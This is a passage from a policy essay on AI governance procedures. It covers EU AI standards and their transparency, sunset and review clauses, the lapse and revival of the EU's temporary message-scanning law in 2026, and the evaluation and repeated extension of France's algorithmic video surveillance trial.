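The Commission's legal argument is plausible, but it allows access only once the standard can no longer change. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, since outsiders see a full draft before the vote. They still can't see which options the committee rejected, or who argued against them.

The complainant also wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude AI companies and their expertise. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but publishing the experts' employers would not exclude anyone. The Commission's only response on disclosure was that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

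Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026, exactly a year after finding maladministration in the Commission's hurried lawmaking, and this time found none. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. She still stressed that measures so important to a law need transparent procedures, and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made these suggestions public two days after the decision.

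Her suggestions are not binding, and they reached the Commission six weeks after it had cited the first standard. They may matter more for the bias standard and the others still in development. A firmer change would need new law. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission had proposed a new regulation on standardisation to replace the 2012 one. Parliament and the Council could use it to require standards bodies to publish affiliations and minutes.

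### Expertise, speed and control

Industry's central role makes practical sense because engineers who build AI systems know which tests are possible, and their companies have to apply the standards, which protect people only if they are usable. But knowing how to measure a hiring tool's error rate does not qualify someone to decide how much inequality the law should accept, and under the current procedure the same committee does both.

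| Route | Who writes the text | What outsiders can read while it can still change | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law | Negotiators for the three institutions | Opening positions; compromises mostly through leaks | Parliament or the Council, by voting no |
| Delegated act | Commission | Usually a draft open for comment | Parliament or the Council, by objecting in time |
| Code of practice | 13 independent experts | Three full drafts, none in the last four months | The Commission and national governments judge whether it is adequate |
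| Harmonised standard | Experts appointed by national standards bodies | A draft at the public enquiry | National standards bodies; the Commission, by refusing to cite it |

Parliament has the least control over the code of practice and the technical standards. If a cited standard falls short of the law, Parliament or any member state can formally object, but the Commission, which approved the standard, decides whether to withdraw it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, found the code adequate. Parliament had no vote on that decision.

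Courts offer a limited remedy. Parliament, the Council or a government can ask the EU courts to annul a delegated act, but private citizens must show that the act affects them directly, which is difficult for someone whose only complaint is that a bias test is too weak. That person would probably have to wait until a system harmed them, sue in a national court and hope the judge referred the question to the Court of Justice. The 2016 case about building stone reached the Court this way, after the damage had occurred. The code is even harder to challenge because it is voluntary.

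### Ministerial powers in the United Kingdom

In 2026 the UK government planned to let ministers extend online safety law to AI chatbots by regulation. Parliament had designed the Online Safety Act 2023 mainly for social media and search services, and some chatbots fall outside it. With this power, ministers could close the gap without a new Act.

Members of the House of Lords have criticised powers of this kind because ministers can use them to change an Act that Parliament debated line by line. Both Houses normally have to approve regulations that amend an Act, but they cannot amend the regulations and very rarely reject them.

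This is formally a stronger check than the EU's, because the regulations need a vote in favour, while a delegated act passes unless 361 members of the European Parliament object. But a British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, and the Commission has none of its own in the European Parliament. The British power would also be broader. The Commission can add high-risk uses only in areas that lawmakers have already listed, whereas the British plan would let a minister decide whether the law covers a whole new type of service. That would allow a faster response to a harmful chatbot than the EU's process does, but a badly drafted rule could take effect just as quickly.

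## Sunset clauses and the EU's temporary law on scanning messages

If lawmakers do nothing, a law with a sunset clause ends, whereas a delegated act takes effect. The EU attached a sunset clause to a law that lets message services search private messages for child sexual abuse, partly with AI. Lawmakers adopted the law in 2021 for three years and extended it in 2024. In March 2026 they failed to agree on a second extension, and the law lapsed for almost four months until they revived it in July.

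### Why lawmakers set an end date

Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that what happens when lawmakers do nothing matters a great deal, because passing any law takes so much effort. Supporters of a temporary law have to get it passed again each time it expires, rather than just once as with a permanent law.

The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would require Congress to reconsider the need for an army every two years in a formal, public vote, and would give opponents a regular occasion to raise the alarm. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued for putting an end date on a tax law because, without one, the president or a single house could block a repeal even after the majority had changed its mind.

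Gerry's argument is stronger in the EU, where Parliament cannot repeal a law unless the Commission proposes the repeal. But Parliament can let a temporary law end by refusing to agree to its renewal.

Gersen thinks temporary laws are especially useful against newly recognised risks, such as terrorism after 2001. Lawmakers can act while they still know little, then use what they learn to adjust or drop the rule. Much AI law is in the same position. But Gersen doubts that expiry always improves decisions. A temporary law may be easier to pass than a permanent one, and lawmakers may examine it less closely when they renew it, so a sunset clause could produce more bad law than it removes. In *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) distinguish between using temporary laws to regulate well and using them as a political device.

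### Evidence from US states and Israel

Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in the United States in 1976. By 2010, 33 states had some form of sunset review, according to a list that the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, took from the Council of State Governments. Most of these laws apply to government agencies. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes the process in Texas. An agency evaluates itself, the staff of a sunset commission analyse its performance and costs, and the commission holds public hearings and makes a recommendation. If the legislature does nothing, the agency closes. Texas reviewed 13 bodies this way in 2024 and 2025.

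For decades, studies found little benefit from sunset laws. States with more sunset provisions did not spend less, and legislatures tended to renew agencies out of inertia, which the reviews were meant to overcome. Quandt and Jones (2026) summarise these results in *An Iridescent Sunset* but object that the studies only found correlations. They used state data from 1963 to 2021 to try to isolate the effect of sunset laws on income per person.

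Their main method compares income changes in states that adopted a sunset law with those in states that did not. They attribute the difference to the law, assuming that income in both groups would otherwise have grown in parallel. For individual states, they also build a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states whose income tracked the adopting state's before its law passed, and measure the gap that followed.

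The first method gives a 59.8% rise in GDP per person, or about $14,000. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, Quandt gives a lower figure of 27%, or about $9,000, within ten years of adoption. The gains faded after about five years, which Quandt attributes to agencies learning to survive a review. On this reading, the first round of reviews removes the least useful agencies and later rounds have little effect.

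Even the lower figure is hard to believe. A typical state government spends much less than 27% of the state's GDP, so savings on agencies alone could not produce such a gain. Most of it would have to come from freer business, and the earlier studies show no sign of an effect that large. States that adopted sunset laws may also have grown faster for other reasons. Alaska had one of the comprehensive laws and began pumping oil from its North Slope in 1977, so a comparison that did not fully account for oil would attribute growth from oil to the sunset law. Quandt reports that the average effect becomes meaningfully smaller without the poorly matched states, and that a subset of states drives the largest estimates.

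Tennessee is the only state with a robust result under the second method. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* explains that since 1991, the state's administrative rules have expired within a year unless the legislature renews them. Tennessee's income per person was about $3,000 higher than that of its synthetic control. New Hampshire and Utah, which also put end dates on rules, had positive but inconclusive results, and Idaho's scheme was too recent to judge. Quandt concludes that sunset laws work when the threat of expiry is credible. That is plausible, but the evidence on rules comes mostly from Tennessee.

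Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, whose *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* urges states to adopt sunset provisions. Jones works at the company Vulcan Technologies. These affiliations don't make the findings wrong, and other economists can check the results because the data and code are public. GDP is also a poor measure of whether lawmakers reconsidered a rule with better evidence.

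*Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2018) came closer to that question by studying how the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, uses temporary laws. Their share of all legislation rose from 3.49% in the first Knesset, elected in 1949, to 15.41% in the nineteenth, which sat from 2013 to 2015. Most of them had expired, contrary to the common belief that legislatures nearly always renew temporary laws. In theory, temporary laws serve as experiments, but the study found that the Knesset's practice was far from this, with little sign that lawmakers had used them to learn.

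### Habit, lobbying and uncertainty

Lawmakers can win sceptics' votes for a temporary law by promising a serious review later. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, favours sunset clauses for AI law but warns in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that the review may leave out critical information or come after the political mood has changed. The law then becomes permanent without the debate the sceptics expected.

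Each expiry also restarts the lobbying. Gersen observes that organised interests can seek favours each time a rule comes up for renewal, and that legislators can extract support from them in return for renewing it. Groups with permanent staff can lobby repeatedly more easily than groups that have to organise a campaign from scratch.

Companies may also hesitate to invest in complying with a rule that could soon disappear. A fixed end date limits this uncertainty, which is partly why Ranchordas thought temporary laws could be compatible with legal certainty. An end date helps less if nobody knows how lawmakers will judge the law when it arrives. Frazier therefore wants lawmakers to set the criteria in advance and have universities evaluate the law independently. Frazier also proposes "sunrise" clauses, under which a law starts only when the regulator has shown that it can enforce it. The Commission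 had a similar plan, since abandoned, to start the high-risk duties only once support was ready.

### How message scanning became a temporary exception

Before December 2020, some webmail and messaging companies already searched their services for child sexual abuse material and reported it to the police or to child protection organisations. That month, a change in EU telecoms law brought these services under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 exempted voluntary scanning from parts of that directive until August 2024. The Commission was to propose a permanent law before then, and did so in May 2022.

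The companies use two kinds of technology. Hashing software turns each image into a digital signature and compares it with the signatures of images that a specialist organisation has verified as abuse, so it finds only known images. To find new ones, or adults who try to groom children, companies need classifiers, AI models that estimate how likely it is that an image or a conversation involves abuse. The two raise different problems because a match with a verified image is strong evidence, while a classifier's result is only an estimate.

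The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) reproduces the text that became the revived law, which contains several safeguards. A person must confirm new material or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Text scanners may look for suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out what a message says. Before scanning, a company must assess the effects on data protection and consult its data protection authority, although companies that were already scanning got up to eight months to do this. Companies may not keep data on a suspected case for longer than a year.

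Companies must also report their errors each year, but the same results can produce very different error rates. Suppose a service scans a billion messages, of which 10,000 contain abuse. Its classifier finds 90% of those and wrongly flags one innocent message in 100,000. It then flags 9,000 messages correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. The company could truthfully report an error rate of 0.001% of innocent messages or 53% of flagged messages. The law requires the "numbers and ratios of errors" and leaves the Commission to design a standard form, so the reported rate depends on which ratio the form requires.

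### One extension, a lapse and a revival

| Date | Step | Vote in Parliament (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Law adopted, to run until August 2024 | |
| May 2022 | Commission proposes the permanent law | |
| 15 February 2024 | Deal to extend the temporary law to 3 April 2026 | |
| 19 December 2025 | Commission proposes a further extension to April 2028 | |
| 11 March 2026 | Parliament backs a shorter and narrower extension | 458, 103, 63 |
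| 16 March | Talks with the Council fail | |
| 26 March | Parliament rejects the extension | 228, 311, 92 |
| 3 April | Law lapses | |
| 2 July | Council adopts a text to revive it | |
| 9 July | Parliament fails to reject that text, but amends it | 314, 276, 17 on rejection |
| 23 July | Council accepts the amendments | |

In the 2024 talks, the Council had not yet agreed its position on the permanent law. Agence Europe reported that lawmakers postponed the expiry date, which meant they did not have to decide whether to allow scanning permanently. The European Commission also designed the next extension as a stopgap until the permanent law was ready, and noted that nobody would need it if that law took effect by 3 April 2026. Unlike the sunset clause in an experiment such as France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance, the expiry date depended on how quickly lawmakers expected to finish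 another law, not on how long it would take to gather evidence.

By March 2026, both the Council and Parliament wanted to extend the law in some form. The Council supported the Commission's text without changes, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Parliament wanted a sixteen-month extension, until August 2027, with stricter conditions, which the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* lists. Neither side moved far enough, so the law lapsed even though the Council and 458 members of Parliament had supported keeping some of it. Hamilton's argument assumes that lawmakers who vote on renewal choose between keeping a rule and dropping it. In this case, most of them wanted to keep the rule, but it lapsed because they disagreed about the terms.

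Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that on the day of the final vote, Europol's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations. Her agency uses the material, and she was making a forecast before the law lapsed, so her warning is not evidence of what the lapse did. Companies learned only eight days in advance that they would lose their legal basis for scanning.

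The Council then sent its own text back to Parliament for a second reading, where the text becomes law unless an absolute majority rejects or amends it. On 9 July, more members voted to reject the revival than to keep it, but the 314 votes to reject fell short of the 360 needed, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). The second reading shifted the burden of winning a majority from supporters of scanning, where the sunset clause had put it, to their opponents.

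The vote also came a week after the Council had adopted its text, although the Treaty gives Parliament three months. In *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), the journalist Tomas Rudl calls the revival a political manoeuvre by Parliament's President, Roberta Metsola of the centre-right EPP group. The EPP had also tried to relaunch talks before the March vote, according to Agence Europe's *Despite a last-ditch attempt by EPP group, European Parliament rejects extension*. The Council followed the Treaty's procedure, but a member who voted in March to let the law end could reasonably feel that the March vote had counted for little.

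Parliament did secure one of its demands, because an absolute majority agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read:

| | Commission and Council, March 2026 | Parliament, March 2026 | Law from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date | 3 April 2028 | 3 August 2027 | 3 April 2028 |
| Search for new images and grooming | Allowed | Only after a specific report about a case | Allowed |
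| End-to-end encrypted messages | Not expressly excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The Council gives up little for now by accepting the exclusion, since companies cannot read these messages in transit anyway. But the exclusion also rules out scanning messages on the user's own device before encryption, the most disputed part of the Commission's original plan for the permanent law. According to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, the Council accepted the amendment with the reservation that this did not settle its position on the permanent law.

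### What the evaluations can show

A representative of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, objected that the Commission's earlier assessment of voluntary scanning did not clearly establish whether mass scanning is proportionate (anoni.net community, 2026, *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*). The data that the revived law requires will probably not settle the question either. Companies must report how much they scan, how many cases they find, how many users complain and how often the technology is wrong. Governments must report how many cases reach the police, how many children investigators identify and how many perpetrators the courts convict.

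These figures can show whether scanning finds a lot or very little and whether errors are becoming rarer, but not how many of the children the police would have found anyway. Convictions may come years after a report. The same image can produce many reports, and the law requires governments to separate these only where they have the information. The figures also don't measure the burden on people of knowing that a company may search their messages. Proportionality depends on weighing that burden against the benefit, so better statistics could narrow the disagreement without ending it.

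Researchers could use the lapse as a rough test by comparing the number of reports before April, between April and July, and afterwards, though the law does not require the Commission to do so. They would need to know which companies stopped scanning and when. Even in November, a Commission official told national diplomats that legal uncertainty was keeping some companies from scanning on a large scale.

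The timing is a bigger weakness than the data. The Commission must report to Parliament and the Council 18 months after the revived law took effect, or about the end of January 2028. The law expires about nine weeks later, on 3 April 2028. The Commission proposed an extension in December 2025, fifteen weeks before the law was due to expire, and even that was too late. Unless the Commission reports early, lawmakers will have to start negotiating a renewal in 2027 without the evaluation that is supposed to inform it.

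### How the deadline affected the permanent law

A deadline gives more bargaining power to the side that would mind a lapse less. From April to July 2026, voluntary scanning had no EU-wide legal basis, which suited Parliament's negotiators better than the Council. During roughly the same period, the negotiators settled most of the permanent law and provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of it. The lapse may have helped bring this about, but the talks had begun in December 2025, so the timing is only weak evidence that it did.

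The main dispute was still unresolved in June. According to classified papers published in Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026), the Council wanted to let companies scan all users voluntarily, while Parliament wanted to require them to scan only suspects. That same month, *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (Euronews, 2026) reported that reviving the temporary law could derail the negotiations.

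Under the rules in place since July, companies may go on scanning unencrypted messages until April 2028, including for new images and grooming, even if negotiations on the permanent law fail. That is close to what many governments want from the permanent law, so the Council has less reason to give way, and opponents of scanning have lost the advantage that the lapse gave them. A sixth political trilogue on 29 September ended without agreement on private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). This fits the warning from June, but negotiators tend to leave the hardest question until last even without a temporary law.

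A classified German diplomatic cable of 18 November, first reported by the French news outlet Contexte, describes the remaining gap from the Council's side. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. France and Hungary would not accept a law that left out grooming. Parliament's team wanted searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved by a judge. The rapporteur, Javier Zarzalejos, had agreed to compromises, but the shadow rapporteurs from the other groups refused to support them. The Irish presidency was therefore considering bypassing the shadow rapporteurs and approaching the leaders of the political groups, though it denied having contacted the leaders.

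Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, defended the refusal by arguing that courts would strike down any text that allowed mass surveillance. The presidency planned to finish at a trilogue on 8 December. On the eve of the ambassadors' vote, Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, publicised a letter from nearly 600 scientists opposing the Council's position. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported that the negotiators had still not agreed on important points as of 2 December. Child protection groups had also campaigned for a permanent legal basis, so both sides had to mobilise repeatedly in a single year over a rule meant to be temporary.

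### A sunset clause or a review clause

A sunset clause and a review clause, such as the one in the AI Act, divide the work differently:

| | Review clause | Sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| If lawmakers do nothing | The rule stays | The rule ends |
| Who has to win a vote | People who want to change or end the rule | People who want to keep it |
| Who can start a change in the EU | The Commission | The Commission, but either Parliament or the Council can let the rule end |
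| Main danger | Nobody acts on the report | Lawmakers renew in a hurry, or lose a rule that most of them want |

US experience suggests that the results of a review depend heavily on who carries it out. Frazier reports that nine federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 of their regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies had revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of cases. That figure may overstate how much the rules improved, since "clarified" could cover a small change of wording, but the contrast is still large. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes giving the job to inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, and running a pilot study to find out whether their reviews are worth the effort.

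Lawmakers can also combine the two. They could let a rule continue by default but require the Commission to either propose an amendment or explain publicly why none is needed, with a vote on that explanation. This would force a decision without the risk that a dispute over details accidentally ends the rule. Parliament would still be unable to repeal a law that the Commission wants to keep. That limitation is the main reason to prefer an end date in some cases.

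### Protections that expire and powers that expire

Whether an accidental lapse is dangerous depends on what the law does. Gersen mentions two US laws that reached their end dates within about two years of each other. The Patriot Act gave the government new surveillance powers after the September 2001 attacks. Following an intense debate and a three-month extension, Congress renewed most of the expiring parts in March 2006. A 1994 ban on certain assault weapons expired after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent.

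The main risk with a power such as surveillance is that lawmakers will renew it out of habit or fear of being blamed for the next attack. The agencies that hold the power have a strong interest in keeping it and information that others lack. A sunset clause counters that advantage because the agencies must justify the power again, and if lawmakers fail to agree on renewal, people regain a freedom they had before.

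Companies restrained by a protection such as a product ban gain if it lapses. They can try to block agreement on its renewal without persuading a majority that the rule is bad. If the ban on nudification apps had been an older rule due to expire in the summer of 2026, the omnibus dispute over AI in medical devices and other products could have ended it. The US government has nevertheless applied sunset clauses to protections on a large scale. Under a 2025 order described in Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Long-Standing Texas Act*, energy regulations lapse unless agencies review and extend them.

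The scanning law is difficult because it both intrudes on people's privacy and protects children. As an intrusion on people whose private messages a company searches, it should end unless lawmakers can justify it. But the months without it may have done unmeasured harm to children shown in abuse images. Lawmakers could have given the search for known images a long or permanent legal basis and set a short end date for AI classifiers, whose error rates are less certain and may change quickly. Parliament's position in March 2026 partly did this by treating the two kinds of search differently, but it gave them the same end date.

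In April 2026, 25 days after the scanning law lapsed, the European Commission promised in its Communication on better lawmaking to use more sunset clauses "where appropriate", together with "well-timed" monitoring and evaluation. Its stated aim is to prevent an unnecessary build-up of rules and reporting requirements. Many such rules require companies to do things that protect other people, so the new sunset clauses are likely to be used where a lapse is riskier. The Communication does not include a method for deciding which laws should expire. The Commission also promised standard wording for sunset, monitoring and evaluation clauses, which could require the evaluation to be published at least a year before the law ends.

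## France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance

France passed a temporary law in May 2023 to test algorithmic video surveillance, whereas the EU's message-scanning law was a stopgap. The French law let police forces and transport companies run AI software on live camera footage at large public events, including the Paris Olympics, until 31 March 2025, while a committee evaluated the results. Parliament has extended the trial twice, and it now runs until the end of 2030.

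### What makes a law an experiment

*Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) defines an experimental regime as a temporary rule that tests a new policy by applying it only to some places or subjects. For example, lawmakers could raise the speed limit by 20 km/h at weekends on some motorways and compare traffic and air quality there with motorways that kept the old limit. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether the new limit or something else, such as the weather, caused a change. If the chosen motorways were unusually quiet, the results would not apply well to the others.

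Courts and scholars now generally accept experimental laws if the statute sets out the objective, the duration and the evaluation criteria. Ranchordás's *Experimental Regulations for AI* (2021) adds that the sample should be representative. The evaluator should also have no stake in the result, and lawmakers should wait for the evaluation before deciding.

France had often fallen short of this. In 2019 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court and the government's adviser on bills, examined two decades of French experiments. According to Ranchordás's summary, many had contradictory objectives or badly chosen samples. Some authorities had adopted a measure generally before evaluating it, or had called something an experiment to support a decision they had already made. Ranchordás cites Van Gestel and Van Dijck, who saw experiments as a way to improve legislation, but warns that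 the label can also give a political choice a false appearance of objectivity.

Experiments also deliberately treat people differently. If a new speed limit were tested on only some motorways, two people driving at the same speed could face different penalties. Courts and scholars long distrusted experimental laws partly for this reason. In 1993 the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether French laws are constitutional, accepted such differences if the law defines the experiment precisely and provides for an evaluation that leads lawmakers to keep, change, extend or abandon the measure. The evaluation therefore helps justify the unequal treatment, and the justification weakens if nobody uses the results.

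The objection is stronger for surveillance than for most experiments. Firms choose to join regulatory sandboxes and usually get lighter rules, whereas people who walked past a camera in the French trial had not volunteered and had no right to object to the processing of their data.

### What the law allowed

Several French towns, including Nice and Marseille, had acquired AI video systems before 2023 without a clear legal basis. In July 2022 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, said that only a specific law, passed after a democratic debate, could authorise such systems for policing. The new law therefore authorised a practice that had already begun, but also restricted it. The CNIL's *Caméras augmentées* (2024) explains that, outside the trial, real-time analysis of footage from cameras in public spaces was in principle forbidden, except for purely statistical purposes.

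Article 10 of *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (2023) covered sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The software could analyse footage from the venues, their surroundings and the public transport serving them. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), the report of the evaluation committee, describes the rules in detail. A decree of August 2023 allowed the software to look for eight things:

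- abandoned objects
- weapons
- fires
- people on the ground after a fall
- people or vehicles in a forbidden or sensitive area
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- crowd movements
- overcrowding

The law banned facial recognition, any other use of biometric data and links to other databases. The software could only raise an alert, and a person had to decide what to do about it. It didn't mark the part of the picture that had triggered the alert, so the operator had to find it. This partly addressed the concern of the CNCDH (2024), the national human rights commission, that people tend to follow a machine's recommendations. Of the two main transport operators, RATP, which runs most of the Paris metro, would have liked a marker on the image, but SNCF, the national railway, wanted its staff to look for themselves.

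The prefect, who represents the state locally, had to authorise each use, for a month at most. The CNIL gave an opinion on the decree that allowed the software, received each authorisation and each user's commitment to comply with the law, and helped draw up the tests for choosing suppliers. Its president also named two members of the evaluation committee.

The Conseil constitutionnel upheld Article 10 in May 2023, partly because of the time limit and the ban on facial recognition. It added that a prefect must end an authorisation immediately once the reasons for it no longer apply.

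Lawmakers had argued about how long the trial should last. According to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the bill then ended the trial on 30 June 2025, and members of President Macron's Renaissance group wanted to bring that forward to 31 December 2024. The final law set the end date at 31 March 2025, although the Conseil d'État had advised a longer trial. The main argument for extending the trial was later that it had been too short.

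### A hurried start

Paris won the Games in 2017, but the government put the law through an accelerated procedure in 2023, as the French human rights league (LDH) points out in its article *Médaille d'or de la surveillance pour la France* (2024). That left little time to prepare. The Interior Ministry awarded the contracts in December 2023, and the first live use was at a Black Eyes Peas concert on 19 April 2024.

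The evaluation was also late. The committee began work in February 2024, but the minister did not formally appoint its members until June. The committee adopted its evaluation protocol, including the indicators it would measure, on 25 July 2024, the day before the opening ceremony and three months after the first live use. The October 2023 decree required the committee to study technical performance, operational effects, the impact on safety and civil liberties, and the public's view of that impact, but it did not specify any result that would end the trial.

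The committee was only partly independent. It had an independent president, and one group of members consisted of four members of Parliament, data protection and technology specialists, civil liberties experts and a mayor whose town had not taken part. A second group of ten represented the police, RATP, SNCF and other interested bodies, and included the Interior Ministry official who chaired the trial's steering committee. The committee also relied on the software's users for most of its figures, and the Paris police did not tell it in time about some of the Olympic sites where they were using the software. But it included at least one open critic. Sandra Regol, a Green member of the Assembly who joined the committee as a replacement in November 2024, had questioned the word "experiment" in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 22 mars 2023* (2023) because the trial would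 continue well beyond the Games.

The trial produced little comparison between suppliers, although its design would have allowed one. The ministry divided the country into three regions, each with a different lead supplier, and made transport a separate lot. Only Cannes and users in the Paris region took part. The Paris users all used software from Wintics, Cannes tested software from Videtics, and nobody used the third supplier's.

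### What the software could detect

From April to December 2024, the police, RATP, SNCF and Cannes used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. By 6 January 2025 the state had committed about €886,000 to the contracts, or roughly €27,000 per event.

The Comité d'évaluation judged each kind of detection separately. SNCF and RATP used only four of the eight. SNCF published the number of analyses it set up for the Olympics, each of which looked for one kind of event on one camera:

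| Detection | Technical performance | SNCF analyses during the Olympics |
|---|---|---|
| People or vehicles in a forbidden area | Broadly satisfactory | 109 |
| People or vehicles going the wrong way | Broadly satisfactory | None |
| Overcrowding | Broadly satisfactory | 50 |
| Crowd movements | Uncertain | 100 |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | 161 |
| Weapons | Uneven | None |
| Fires | Very unsatisfactory | None |
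| People on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | None |

Even the detections that worked well produced errors. A camera flattens a scene into two dimensions, so a person standing on a platform could appear to be on the tracks. At the Olympic rowing site in Vaires-sur-Marne, the software mistook animals, insects and branches moving in the wind for intruders. During calibration, the police found that the software confused people on the ground with objects of a similar size, and they did not use that detection in live operations.

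SNCF reported a precision of 100% for overcrowding, which means that every alert was correct. Precision does not count the events that the software missed. If it raised five alerts, all correct, and missed fifteen other crushes, its precision would be 100%, but it would have found only 25% of the 20 events. Measuring this second rate requires someone to watch the same footage and record what the software missed, or to stage events to test it. The committee repeatedly asked for checks on a sample of footage, but users carried them out only occasionally. SNCF compared the alerts with its own incident records and found no missed event of the relevant kinds. The Paris police ran no such tests of their own, although they did check one day at Vaires-sur-Marne when the committee asked.

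To avoid distracting their staff, users also often set a high threshold for overcrowding, such as more than ten people at a density of over five per square metre, which made the results look cleaner. This was reasonable for a control room, but when the software detected no overcrowding during the Cannes film festival, it was hard to tell whether there was none or the system was not sensitive enough.

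The committee called the operational benefit "limited but real". Alerts led to very few interventions. In one, an operator spotted a person on the tracks in the Eurostar area of the Gare du Nord after an alert, and police later stopped them. No alert in the RATP network led to an official police report, and none in Cannes led to an arrest. The software was most useful for finding people in forbidden areas or going the wrong way. It was less useful during the Olympics, which had justified the trial, than at ordinary events, because so many police officers were already on the ground.

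The committee concluded that the trial, in its existing form, did not infringe civil liberties, but that the public had not been given enough information. It declined to say whether Parliament should drop the technology, extend the trial or make it permanent, calling this a political choice.

### From 2025 to 2030

| Law | End date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Olympics law, May 2023 | 31 March 2025 | The trial lapsed |
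| Transport security bill, 2025 | 31 December 2027 | The Conseil constitutionnel struck out the extension |
| Law on the 2030 Winter Games | 31 December 2027 | Parliament moved the date before it arrived |
| RIPOST law, 2026 | 31 December 2030 | In force |

The evaluation was supposed to reach Parliament three months before the trial ended, but the committee's report is dated January 2025. Supporters had little time to pass another law, and the first extension went into a transport security bill that was already under discussion. Pauget's *Amendement no 211 (Rect)* proposed adding almost three years to the trial, and the Assembly agreed.

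The French Constitution requires an amendment at first reading to have at least an indirect link to the bill. On 24 April 2025 the Conseil constitutionnel ruled that the amendment extending the trial had no such link, as La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group, noted in a later submission to the Conseil. The ruling concerned the choice of bill, so Parliament could still extend the trial in a more suitable one. But the trial had already ended on 31 March, and it had not resumed by December 2025, when the next extension was still in committee.

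That extension was Article 35 of the bill on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps. It was due to end on 31 December 2027, more than two years before those Games. In the committee debate, reported by the Assemblée nationale, one speaker defended the date, saying that an experiment should not go on for ever. In *Amendement n° CL7*, the Socialists Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues (2025) tried to delete the article. In *Amendement n° CL45*, Guitton, Bordes and colleagues (2025), from the far-right Rassemblement National, tried to end the trial a year earlier. In *Amendement n° CL44*, they tried to limit it to the Games themselves, arguing that the subject deserved its own bill. The committee rejected all three amendments.

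Parliament changed the trial's end date again in a public order law known as RIPOST. The minister responsible for the law, Laurent Nuñez, had been the Paris police prefect during the 2024 Games, when his force was one of the main users of the software. On 20 May 2026, the Senate debated an article to extend and widen the trial (Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026)). The Assembly removed the article, but in July it adopted a government amendment restoring it. The amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, moved the end date to 31 December 2030 and the deadline for the next evaluation from September 2027 to September 2030. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

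According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the new law lets the software watch not only events but also the surroundings of buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. Authorisations can last three months instead of one, and prefects can renew them for as long as the threat persists. The government's amendment described the trial's purposes as strictly unchanged. The risks it addresses are the same, but an authorisation that a prefect can renew indefinitely for a permanent site is very different from one for a concert.

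### Did the evaluation affect the decision?

La Quadrature du Net describes a strategy of small steps, in which each temporary law makes people more used to the technology and prevents a real debate about it. Renaissance Numérique (2023), a French think tank, called the scheme a "pseudo-experiment" before the software was in use. Later events support much of this criticism. The trial was due to last less than two years but will now last more than seven and a half, and an Assemblée nationale report on a separate bill borrows the Olympics law's safeguards to cover AI cameras in shops.

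However, the Conseil constitutionnel stopped the first extension, the Assembly temporarily removed the third, and members of both houses dropped a provision on AI cameras in shops from the RIPOST bill during their final negotiations. The law also appears, from its published description, to have kept its ban on facial recognition so far. The CNIL learned of a case in which police had used facial recognition in a criminal investigation, but with different software, which analyses recorded footage.

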